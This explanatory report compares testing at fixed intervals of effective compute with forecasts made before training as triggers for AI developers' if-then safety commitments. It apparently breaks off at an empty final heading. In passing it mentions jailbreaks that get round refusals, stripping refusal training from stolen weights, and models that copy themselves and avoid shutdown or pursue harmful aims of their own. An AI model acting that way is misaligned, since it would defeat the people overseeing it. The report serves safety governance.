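# Frequent evaluation versus advance forecasting as the basis for if-then AI commitments

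## If-then commitments and what can trigger them

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a particular dangerous capability, specified safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay training or release until they are. AI companies have made such commitments voluntarily since 2023. They most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, where a single failure could do very great harm.

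Carrying out the "then" half of a commitment is largely a matter of engineering and security. To apply the "if" half, somebody has to decide from evidence whether a model has the specified capability, is close to it, or will have it once training ends. A developer can base that decision on tests of an existing model or on a prediction about a future one. Tests and predictions are available at different times and go wrong in different ways, so the choice between them affects how much protection a commitment gives.

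### An example: advice on making weapons

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) worked through one commitment in detail. Holden Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments the year before. He disclosed that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, so he has a stake in the subject.

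Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and very few of them would want to. A language model that could replace an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone able to use the model. He therefore proposed a threshold (he calls it a "tripwire"), meaning the level of a dangerous capability at which a commitment requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold when it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggested that this person would have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

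Safeguards are the measures a developer must take when a model reaches a threshold, and Karnofsky's example has two. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Neither measure is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model must be stored securely.

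A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky noted that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before any model reaches the threshold. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, which requires the developer to act some distance below the threshold.

How large the buffer must be depends on lead time, the time a developer needs to build a safeguard after recognising the need for it. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that if-then commitments make sense mainly where safeguards are costly or need long preparation. Where a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible. Lead times will therefore tend to be long in the cases that these commitments cover. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate protection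 for the weights takes eighteen months to build and that the developer's warning comes six months before the threshold. The developer must then spend a year either holding back its work or keeping a dangerous model without adequate protection.

When Karnofsky wrote, he thought even the best models probably fell short of this threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its own stricter safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had acted as a precaution where models had clearly approached a threshold but might or might not have passed it.

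### Origins

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. The general design appeared a week later in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and had been consulting several parties on the idea. It wanted each developer to specify which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it would need, and which tests would give early warning, and to state that it was ready to pause. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer kept its commitments.

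Part of METR's case was political. People who think AI could soon be extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that halts development only when testers observe dangerous capabilities. The first group expects the rule to halt development soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond the testing. METR added that the tests must be accurate enough, and it was not sure anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

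The phrase "if-then commitments" spread through the academic and policy debate. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) urged the major companies to set out such commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the companies undertook, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", which left each company free to decide how early to begin its assessments.

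A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Developers revise their policies, so these numbers may change. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

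### Evidence for the "if"

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed the weapons-advice threshold. The ideal experiment, as Karnofsky described it, would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. No one could responsibly run this experiment. Testers can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless substitute that poses similar difficulties, but such trials are expensive and slow. Most tests at the time were much simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that did badly on the questions was unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but a good score was much weaker evidence that a model would make one, because answering questions is far easier than guiding an amateur through months of practical work.

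The result also depends on the testers' skill at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better prompts, access to tools, or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on the task). A model that seems to lack an ability may show it when someone prompts it differently. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if its training data contained similar problems, and the model may then fail on a new kind of problem.

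For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues concluded that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Decisions that depend on a model being below a capability threshold therefore need large safety margins, though better tests would let developers shrink them. Bengio and colleagues also called for methods to predict capabilities before training. Developers can make such predictions without waiting for a finished model, but they must infer them from other models and cannot check them until training is under way.

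### What each moment can still prevent

A developer can gather evidence for the "if" at several points in a model's life. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed using nearly all of them. Before a large training run, the developer would study earlier models and small experimental ones and try to forecast the results of the planned run. During the run, researchers would regularly test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The developer would review the model again before release, and possibly before its own staff began to use it. Monitoring and new tests would continue after release, because users find applications and prompting methods that nobody foresaw.

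A developer has fewer options at later points. The table lists what the developer can still prevent at each point if the evidence is good and the developer acts on it immediately.

| Moment | Evidence available | Still preventable | Too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast from earlier and smaller models | The existence of the dangerous model, and so all harm from it | Nothing |
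| During training | Tests on checkpoints | Further growth in capability; any use of the model | Theft of a checkpoint that has already happened; misbehaviour earlier in the run |
| After training, before internal use | Tests on the finished model | Misuse by staff; sabotage by the model in the company's own work; misuse by outsiders through the product | Theft that has already happened |
| Before public release | Fuller tests and experience from internal use | Misuse by the public; publication of the weights | Theft or internal harm that has already happened |
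| After release | Monitoring, incident reports and new tests | Further misuse, if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it | Harm already done; use of any weights the developer has published |

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that the greatest loss of control comes at training. A company can end the risks from a model's use by taking it off the market or telling staff to stop using it. Ending a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the company still has the weights. METR accepted that testing before release prevents many harms, such as cybercrime by customers, but objected to treating unreleased models as safe. It recommended earlier tests, better forecasts and stronger security.

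The right time for a decision therefore depends on the safeguard. In its original weapons example, METR said that security against theft must be strong before it is safe to build the model, whereas monitoring and user restrictions must be ready before anyone uses it, including the company's own employees. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI withholds a model from deployment until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A test shortly before release can be early enough to enforce the deployment rule, but it is too late to enforce the development rule.

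Acting earlier also risks delaying a harmless model and whatever good it would have done. Shevlane and colleagues thought that worrying results should be enough to delay a scheduled training run or pause one in progress, and that the developer might then change its methods or train a smaller model. They advised companies to plan for such interruptions, for example by keeping other useful projects ready to run on the idle computers.

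### Tests or forecasts

An evaluation trigger is a rule that acts on test results from an existing model or checkpoint. A forecast trigger acts on a prediction of what a model will be able to do, made before its training begins.

The early case for evaluation triggers came from doubt about forecasts. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2023), argued that AI improves predictably in general but that it is very difficult to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore chose to test often as models grew. Its first policy set the interval at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. Shevlane and colleagues wanted forecasts but also recognised this difficulty, because some abilities emerge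 only in larger models and a developer studying smaller ones may see no sign of them.

METR's argument about theft favors advance forecasting, but it does not conflict with Amodei's argument. Forecasts of particular skills may be poor, and tests may still come too late for some of the most important harms. Forecast triggers also give up some of the political advantage that METR saw in if-then commitments. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree to wait for a test result, but they will find it harder to agree on a prediction because the prediction is largely what they disagree about.

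Three difficulties limit how far a developer can rely on tests alone. One is evaluation lag, the time between a model gaining a capability and a decision based on a test result. Anthropic found that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

Testing sooner does not solve the separate problem of incomplete elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A test on the day training ended would have missed this. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model could do with better elicitation.

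A developer may learn that a model has crossed a threshold only after the crossing, when the model may already be some way past it. This distance is known as overshoot. If the developer starts work on the safeguards only then, they will still take the full lead time to prepare, while the weights that need protecting are already on the company's servers.

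## Triggering on evaluations at fixed intervals of effective compute

A developer can limit overshoot by testing more often, because a model then grows less between tests. Full tests are slow and expensive, so the developer has to decide how much growth to allow between rounds. In the first frontier safety policies, developers measured this growth in effective compute. Three developers set the allowed growth, called the evaluation interval, at twofold, fourfold and sixfold.

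### Measuring effective compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with four times as much computing power as its predecessor, using a new method that needs half as much computing power to get the same results. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 2 = 8.

Researchers call the factor of two a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this gain as the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level.

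To estimate the gain, a developer relies on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a training run and the resulting model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Suppose that with the old method, every doubling of compute removes 10 percent of the loss that training can still remove. Four times the compute is two doublings, which would leave 81 percent of that loss. If the new model has only 73 percent left, the old method would have needed three doublings to match it, so the developer can credit the new model with 8 times the effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* took this approach, defining effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in technique and giving loss on a test set as one way to track it.

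The same reasoning yields an estimate of how fast methods improve across the industry. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the remaining constants to data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, then fitted the equation to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). At 8 months per halving, a developer that kept its training compute constant would still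 pass a fourfold interval of effective compute every 16 months.

### Limits of the scale

Estimates of this rate differ enough to change when a test is due. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that put the halving time between 6 and 8 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates about 2 months by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. At that rate, a developer would cross a fourfold interval in 4 months through better methods alone.

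Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, and that effective compute does not distinguish between these effects. A developer testing its most advanced model mainly cares about the frontier, so a rate measured on models that are catching up may be too high for its purposes.

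The gain from a method can also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models using the Transformer, the design on which current language models are based, and the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolated that it would be about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 training runs. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying these results to today's largest models requires a long extrapolation.

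If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gap in effective compute between two models depends on which older method a developer uses as its reference. They considered a series of Transformers with a fixed design, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a simpler Transformer. They put the growth of raw compute at about 4.1 times a year, so effective compute for the same models grows either 6.7 or 4.1 times a year, depending on the reference. Under a sixfold rule, the developer would have to run new tests after a year if it used LSTMs as the reference, but not if it used the simpler Transformer.

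A developer could instead measure each improvement separately and multiply the results, but this can overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the improvements they had studied, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. A developer using fourfold intervals would have counted two intervals from the predicted gain but only one from the measured gain.

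#### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws like the one above describe pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Reinforcement learning is the main technique behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

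*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Their best guess was that o1 was GPT-4o with additional training, and that this training probably used less than 10 percent of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4o.

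A developer that only added up computing operations would have recorded growth of at most 1.1 times, too little to require a test under any of the three rules. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times as much pretraining to match o1, which is enough to require a test under all three.

The second method is clearly better for a safety rule, but it is hard to apply in general. Epoch's figure comes from science and mathematics questions, and the gain in a dangerous skill such as laboratory troubleshooting could be much larger or smaller. Forethought found no work that cleanly estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning, partly because much of the benefit probably lies in how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

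A developer can partly avoid the problem by measuring performance on many benchmarks instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and estimates progress both by how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one and by how much more capable models become at the same compute. But the scale averages over ordinary benchmarks, and a model can improve more in one dangerous field than it does on average.

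Raw compute is becoming less informative. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about 10 times every three to five months, compared with 4 to 5 times a year for pretraining. Total training compute can even fall from one model to its successor. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

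#### Inference and distillation

A model may also do better, without being retrained, because its user uses more compute on each answer (inference compute). *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) discusses a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pretraining compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would then be equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is more than a full interval under any of the three rules.

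Ord warned against relying on this formula. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the solution objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute adds little. Users can also use a thousand times the normal amount of compute on one hard problem and nothing extra on the next, so the same model has no single position on the scale.

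One remedy is to track the growth of training efficiency and inference efficiency separately, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does in its mathematical model of AI progress. A testing policy can do something similar by fixing the inference budget of each test. In its 2023 tests of autonomous capabilities, Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 for each attempt at a task, about what it would cost to employ a human expert for eight hours. The result is then valid for users who spend about that much.

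Distillation causes errors in the other accounts of effective compute. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student learns far more than it would from the same amount of ordinary training. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 percent of its teacher's training compute. If only the student's own training is counted, its compute appears about thirty times lower than that of a model it nearly equals. This error matters mainly when the teacher is a larger model that nobody has tested.

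Compute can also overstate a model's capability. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that distillation and overtraining together require 10 to 100 times more training compute to make inference about 10 times cheaper. Two models could therefore be equally capable even if one used 100 times more training compute.

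Effective compute is nevertheless still used. *GATE* accepts most of these limitations and keeps the concept as a useful simplification, partly because major AI companies plan with it. Epoch AI added that developers decide roughly how much training compute to use before a run begins, and that others can audit it afterwards and compare it across companies. An interval rule also depends less on the scale than a rule that takes compute as proof of danger, because it uses the scale only to decide when to test again, and the tests look for the dangerous capability directly. Errors in the scale make those tests early or late, but a developer can allow for moderate errors with a buffer.

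### The first interval rules

#### Anthropic, September 2023

Anthropic applied its fourfold rule during training runs as well as between them. Its first policy also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic used the tests to look for signs that a model was nearing the next level.

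Anthropic acknowledged that it could overshoot a threshold, so it aimed to make its warning tests easy enough to give a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue during testing. Suppose a model needs 6.1 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold and shows no warning signs at one round of tests. After a fourfold increase, it still needs about 1.5 times as much, and the developer can use that remaining margin to finish testing and stop.

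If a model passed the warning tests, Anthropic would first check whether the safeguards for the next level were ready. If they were, it would activate them and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate, and what it did next would depend on what it found:

- If the tests had been too cautious and the model was not close to the threshold, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and then resume.
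- If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. A review would follow, and perhaps more frequent tests.

Under a further provision, if Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model completely.

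The first of these outcomes is necessary because cautious tests will sometimes raise false alarms. It also lets a company under commercial pressure resume training by deciding that its own tests were too strict. The policy required a thorough analysis before such a decision, but Anthropic would carry out that analysis itself.

Testing in the middle of a run was difficult because an unfinished model has not been through the later stages of training, and its performance may not rise steadily with compute. Anthropic therefore promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, and suggested that it might eventually compensate for what an unfinished model lacks by making the tasks easier.

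#### OpenAI, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the shortest interval. The company would test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It would test versions of the model without safety measures, fine-tuned for the particular misuse being tested.

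The provision for breakthroughs addresses a weakness of any rule based on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly discover improvements worth about 1.2 times in compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. A single tenfold improvement could take a model past a sixfold buffer. A developer that tests whenever it adopts such an improvement does not need to estimate the gain correctly first. It does have to recognise the improvement as major, however, and some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured looked modest in small experiments and became large only at scale.

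#### Google DeepMind, May 2024

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had the longest interval. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. This follows from the formula for training compute, because increasing parameters and data in equal proportion multiplies each by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

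Google required its researchers to be confident that a model would pass the warning tests *before* it came within sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. A model that fails the warning tests should then be unable to reach the threshold before the next round of tests.

This condition is demanding because it requires predicting how a test score relates to a dangerous ability that no model yet has. An evaluation trigger of this kind therefore depends on a forecast, although a shorter one than a developer would need before training. If the tests only just satisfy the condition, a model that is 6.1 times short of the threshold at one round will be almost there by the next, and the developer will have hardly any time to run the tests.

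If a model passed the warning tests before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model below the threshold, such as designing more precise tests.

All three companies have since revised their rules, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies mainly on written risk reports.

### The rules in a single training run

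Suppose a developer has tested a model and now trains a larger one with the same methods, so that raw and effective compute are equal. The run uses compute at a constant rate and ends at 10 times the compute of the tested model. When the run is 10 percent complete, the new model has used as much compute as the old one. It reaches twice that amount at 20 percent, four times at 40 percent, and eight times at 80 percent. The table compares this run with a smaller one that ends at 3.9 times the tested model's compute. It leaves out tests that a policy requires for other reasons, such as the passing of three months.

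| Rule | Tests during the 10x run | Growth after the last test | Tests during the 3.9x run | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | At 20%, 40% and 80% | 1.25x | At 51% | 1.95x |
| 4x | At 40% | 2.5x | None | 3.9x |
| 6x | At 60% | 1.67x | None | 3.9x |

Tests under the twofold rule get further apart in time as the run continues, so the developer has the least time between tests early on, when the model is smallest. If the larger run takes 100 days, the tests fall on days 20, 40 and 80. The developer has 20 days to complete the first round before the second is due, and 40 days to complete the second before the third.

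A shorter interval can leave more growth untested at the end of a run. In the larger run, the sixfold rule requires its only test at 60 percent, so the finished model has 1.67 times the effective compute of the version tested. The fourfold rule requires its test at 40 percent, which leaves a factor of 2.5. The result depends on where the run stops. The fourfold rule still gives the earlier warning, and over a hundredfold increase it requires three tests where the sixfold rule requires two.

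Under the fourfold rule, the developer can finish the 3.9x run without testing the model, and only the three-month rule or a separate review before release will catch the omission. The developer therefore has to measure growth from the last model it tested. If it measured from the untested model instead, a second 3.9x increase would bring total growth to about 15 times without the compute rule requiring a test.

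Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a model, Claude Opus 4.1, that fell within the interval. By then, Anthropic required comprehensive tests when a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant fields, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Both conditions were measured from the last comprehensively assessed model. Opus 4.1 met neither, so the policy required no new tests, but Anthropic voluntarily ran a set of automated ones.

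Errors in measuring effective compute also change when tests happen. Suppose the 10x run uses a method that is twice as efficient, and the developer has not noticed. It tests the model 40 percent of the way through the run, believing that the model has 4 times the effective compute of the last one tested, when it actually has 8 times. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would not have covered this error, because a model just outside the buffer at the previous test would have crossed the threshold before the next one.

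### Precursor capabilities

Tests at fixed intervals can give early warning only if they can detect something before the dangerous capability appears. Developers therefore look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities they expect to appear first.

Anthropic described one such set of tests in its 2023 policy. The danger was a model that could survive and copy itself on the open internet while avoiding shutdown. The precursors were simpler tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours, such as fine-tuning an open model to give it a hidden flaw. The model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic reasoned that a developer could probably raise a 10 percent success rate a good deal with little effort. Passing half of the tasks would trigger the policy. Anthropic chose half rather than a higher threshold to create the buffer.

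In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, written at MIRI, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that this approach assumes that dangerous capabilities have measurable precursors and that testers can detect these precursors before the capabilities emerge. They considered both assumptions poorly supported and described two ways the approach can fail.

In the first, the tests are too infrequent. The precursor appears first, but the gap between it and the dangerous capability is smaller than the developer expected. Suppose the gap is threefold in effective compute and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. One round takes place just before the precursor appears and finds nothing. By the next round, the model has both the precursor and the dangerous capability, and is about 1.3 times past the threshold. With a twofold interval, the developer would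 have found the precursor while the model was still a factor of about 1.5 below the threshold.

In the second failure, there is no warning period because the dangerous capability arrives without the expected precursor or at the same time as it. Barnett and Thiergart suggested that this could happen if some third factor caused both. Suppose a model fails at both four-hour tasks and month-long projects because it loses track of its plan. A new training method that fixes this could make it capable of both at once. Barnett and Thiergart added that a better way of eliciting a model's abilities could have the same effect without any new training.

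Missing the warning matters less when the risk is misuse by outsiders, because the developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart were more worried about a model with harmful aims of its own, which could cause a loss of control before release, during training or internal use.

Their argument shows that a developer cannot infer safety from the absence of a precursor without separate evidence about the gap, but it does not establish how often either failure will occur. Developers can get evidence about the gap for some capabilities by looking back at earlier models to see in what order skills appeared and how much effective compute separated them. For a capability that no model has yet shown, they have to assume that the same pattern will continue.

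### Shorter intervals, larger buffers and finer measures

Proponents of interval testing can reply that a developer is free to adjust the rules. Anthropic expected to do this as the risks increased, and mentioned testing after every twofold increase in effective compute or adopting a more cautious buffer at higher safety levels.

Shorter intervals deal well with the first failure. If the interval is smaller than the gap between the precursor and the danger, at least one test will fall inside the gap. They help less with the second, where the gap is zero. Frequent tests will then reveal the dangerous capability soon after it appears and so limit the overshoot, but the developer still has no time to prepare safeguards. The number of tests also rises quickly as the intervals shrink. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a twofold rule requires six rounds and a fourfold rule three,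 and each round may include fine-tuning the model and weeks of expert work. Anthropic proposed to save some of this effort by testing in stages, starting with a set of questions that is easy to run and giving the more demanding tests only to models that did well on it.

A developer can enlarge the buffer by choosing easier precursors or a lower pass mark. It then gets an earlier warning but pauses more often for models that turn out to be harmless. A larger buffer can make up for a gap that is somewhat smaller than expected or for an error in measuring effective compute. Like a shorter interval, it works only if some easier ability comes first.

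The third adjustment is to measure precursors more finely. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed that developers replace their loosely worded thresholds with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the skills a model needs to perform a dangerous action. The list would break each dangerous capability into a chain of such skills, ordered from the most basic to those closest to catastrophe. Companies would commit to particular safeguards when a model acquired particular skills on the list.

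The word "without" makes this stricter than the usual idea of a precursor. If a skill is necessary for the dangerous capability, a model that lacks the skill does not yet have the capability. But the definition does not guarantee a gap between gaining the skill and gaining the capability. A model could acquire the last few skills in the chain together, and the developer would again have no warning. Testers may also be wrong about which skills are necessary, because a model might reach the same result by a route they did not consider.

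A longer chain does provide more information when skills arrive one at a time. A developer testing for a single precursor learns only whether the model has it, but a developer testing for ten can see how much effective compute separated each skill from the next, and can shorten its evaluation intervals if the gaps are shrinking. Pistillo suggested that the list could serve as a "best-guess forecasting tool" for this reason. He also argued that narrow skills are easier to test for than "meaningfully improved assistance", on which reasonable observers may differ, and that outsiders could more easily check whether a company had kept its commitments.

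Pistillo considered the objection that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write such a list, so any attempt would be incomplete from the start and soon out of date. Formal standardisation would make this worse, because the international standards body ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, better pretraining methods alone would raise effective compute more than twentyfold in that time. Pistillo proposed starting with the skills that experts already agree on. Companies could settle a first version through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and standards organisations could refine it later.

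## Triggering on forecasts made before training

Interval testing already depends on short-term forecasts of how far a model can advance between tests. A forecast trigger extends the prediction to a model that has not been trained yet. If the predicted capability is too close to a threshold, the developer must prepare the safeguards before training or change its plans. A perfect forecast would remove evaluation lag and overshoot, so the method's value depends mostly on how accurate real forecasts are.

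### From earlier models to a planned run

Suppose a developer wants to forecast its next model's score on a benchmark of hacking tasks. One earlier model scored 20 percent. A second, trained with four times the effective compute, scored 35 percent. The next model will use 16 times as much effective compute as the second.

Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 percent. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

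score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the logarithm of effective compute, and the forecaster chooses a and b to fit the earlier models' scores. Converting each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate, turns the curve into a straight line. The two earlier models have log-odds of −1.39 and −0.62, so a fourfold increase in compute added 0.77. A further 16-fold increase is two such steps, which brings the log-odds to about 0.92, or a score of 71 percent.

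Extending the percentages themselves in a straight line would have given 65 percent, and the mistake can be much larger when scores are low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) blamed this mistake for some of his low forecasts, because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent.

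#### Errors in the fit

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the developer cannot check its slope. If a fourfold increase really adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the next model will score 59 percent, and if it adds 1.0, the model will score 80 percent. A mistake in measuring effective compute can also make the forecast wrong. If the developer overlooks a method that makes the new run twice as efficient, the same trend gives 79 percent instead of 71.

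Real forecasters have more data, but not much more, because only a few models are at the frontier at any time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then used it to predict the score. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, or a single number (the first principal component) that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks.

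Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error in percentage points. This is an average that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
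| Through combined benchmark results | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method started from the release date, which is awkward for a forecast trigger. A developer can use it to predict how good the industry's best model will be next January, but not how much less capable its own model would be if it halved the size of the training run. The developer needs a method based on compute for that, and the best of those had an error of 10.5 points. Developers know their own compute, though outsiders usually do not. These errors also come from short forecasts, some covering only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues had little evidence about longer periods.

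The scores used in the fit also depend on elicitation, and weak elicitation makes the forecast too low. With a simple toolset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of a set of programming problems, while the best public system using the same model solved 62 percent.

#### Errors in the extrapolation

Even a good fit is useful only if the trend continues. Pimpale and colleagues took almost all their data from models that had improved mainly through more pretraining. They warned that reasoning models, which had just appeared, might speed up progress beyond what they forecast. Todd faced the same problem in early 2025, because capabilities had been rising faster since 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and those forecasts were too low because the new trend continued.

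#### From a score to a dangerous capability

The developer now has a predicted score of 71 percent, but its threshold concerns attacks on real systems. It has to judge what score would indicate that a model could carry out such attacks. No earlier model has had this capability, so the developer has no examples from which to learn how scores relate to it.

Benchmark scores can make a model look more useful than it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A developer that took a record score to mean a model could do the job would have expected too much. Forecasters have also expected too little of models, in both biology and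 mathematics.

#### The error range and the threshold

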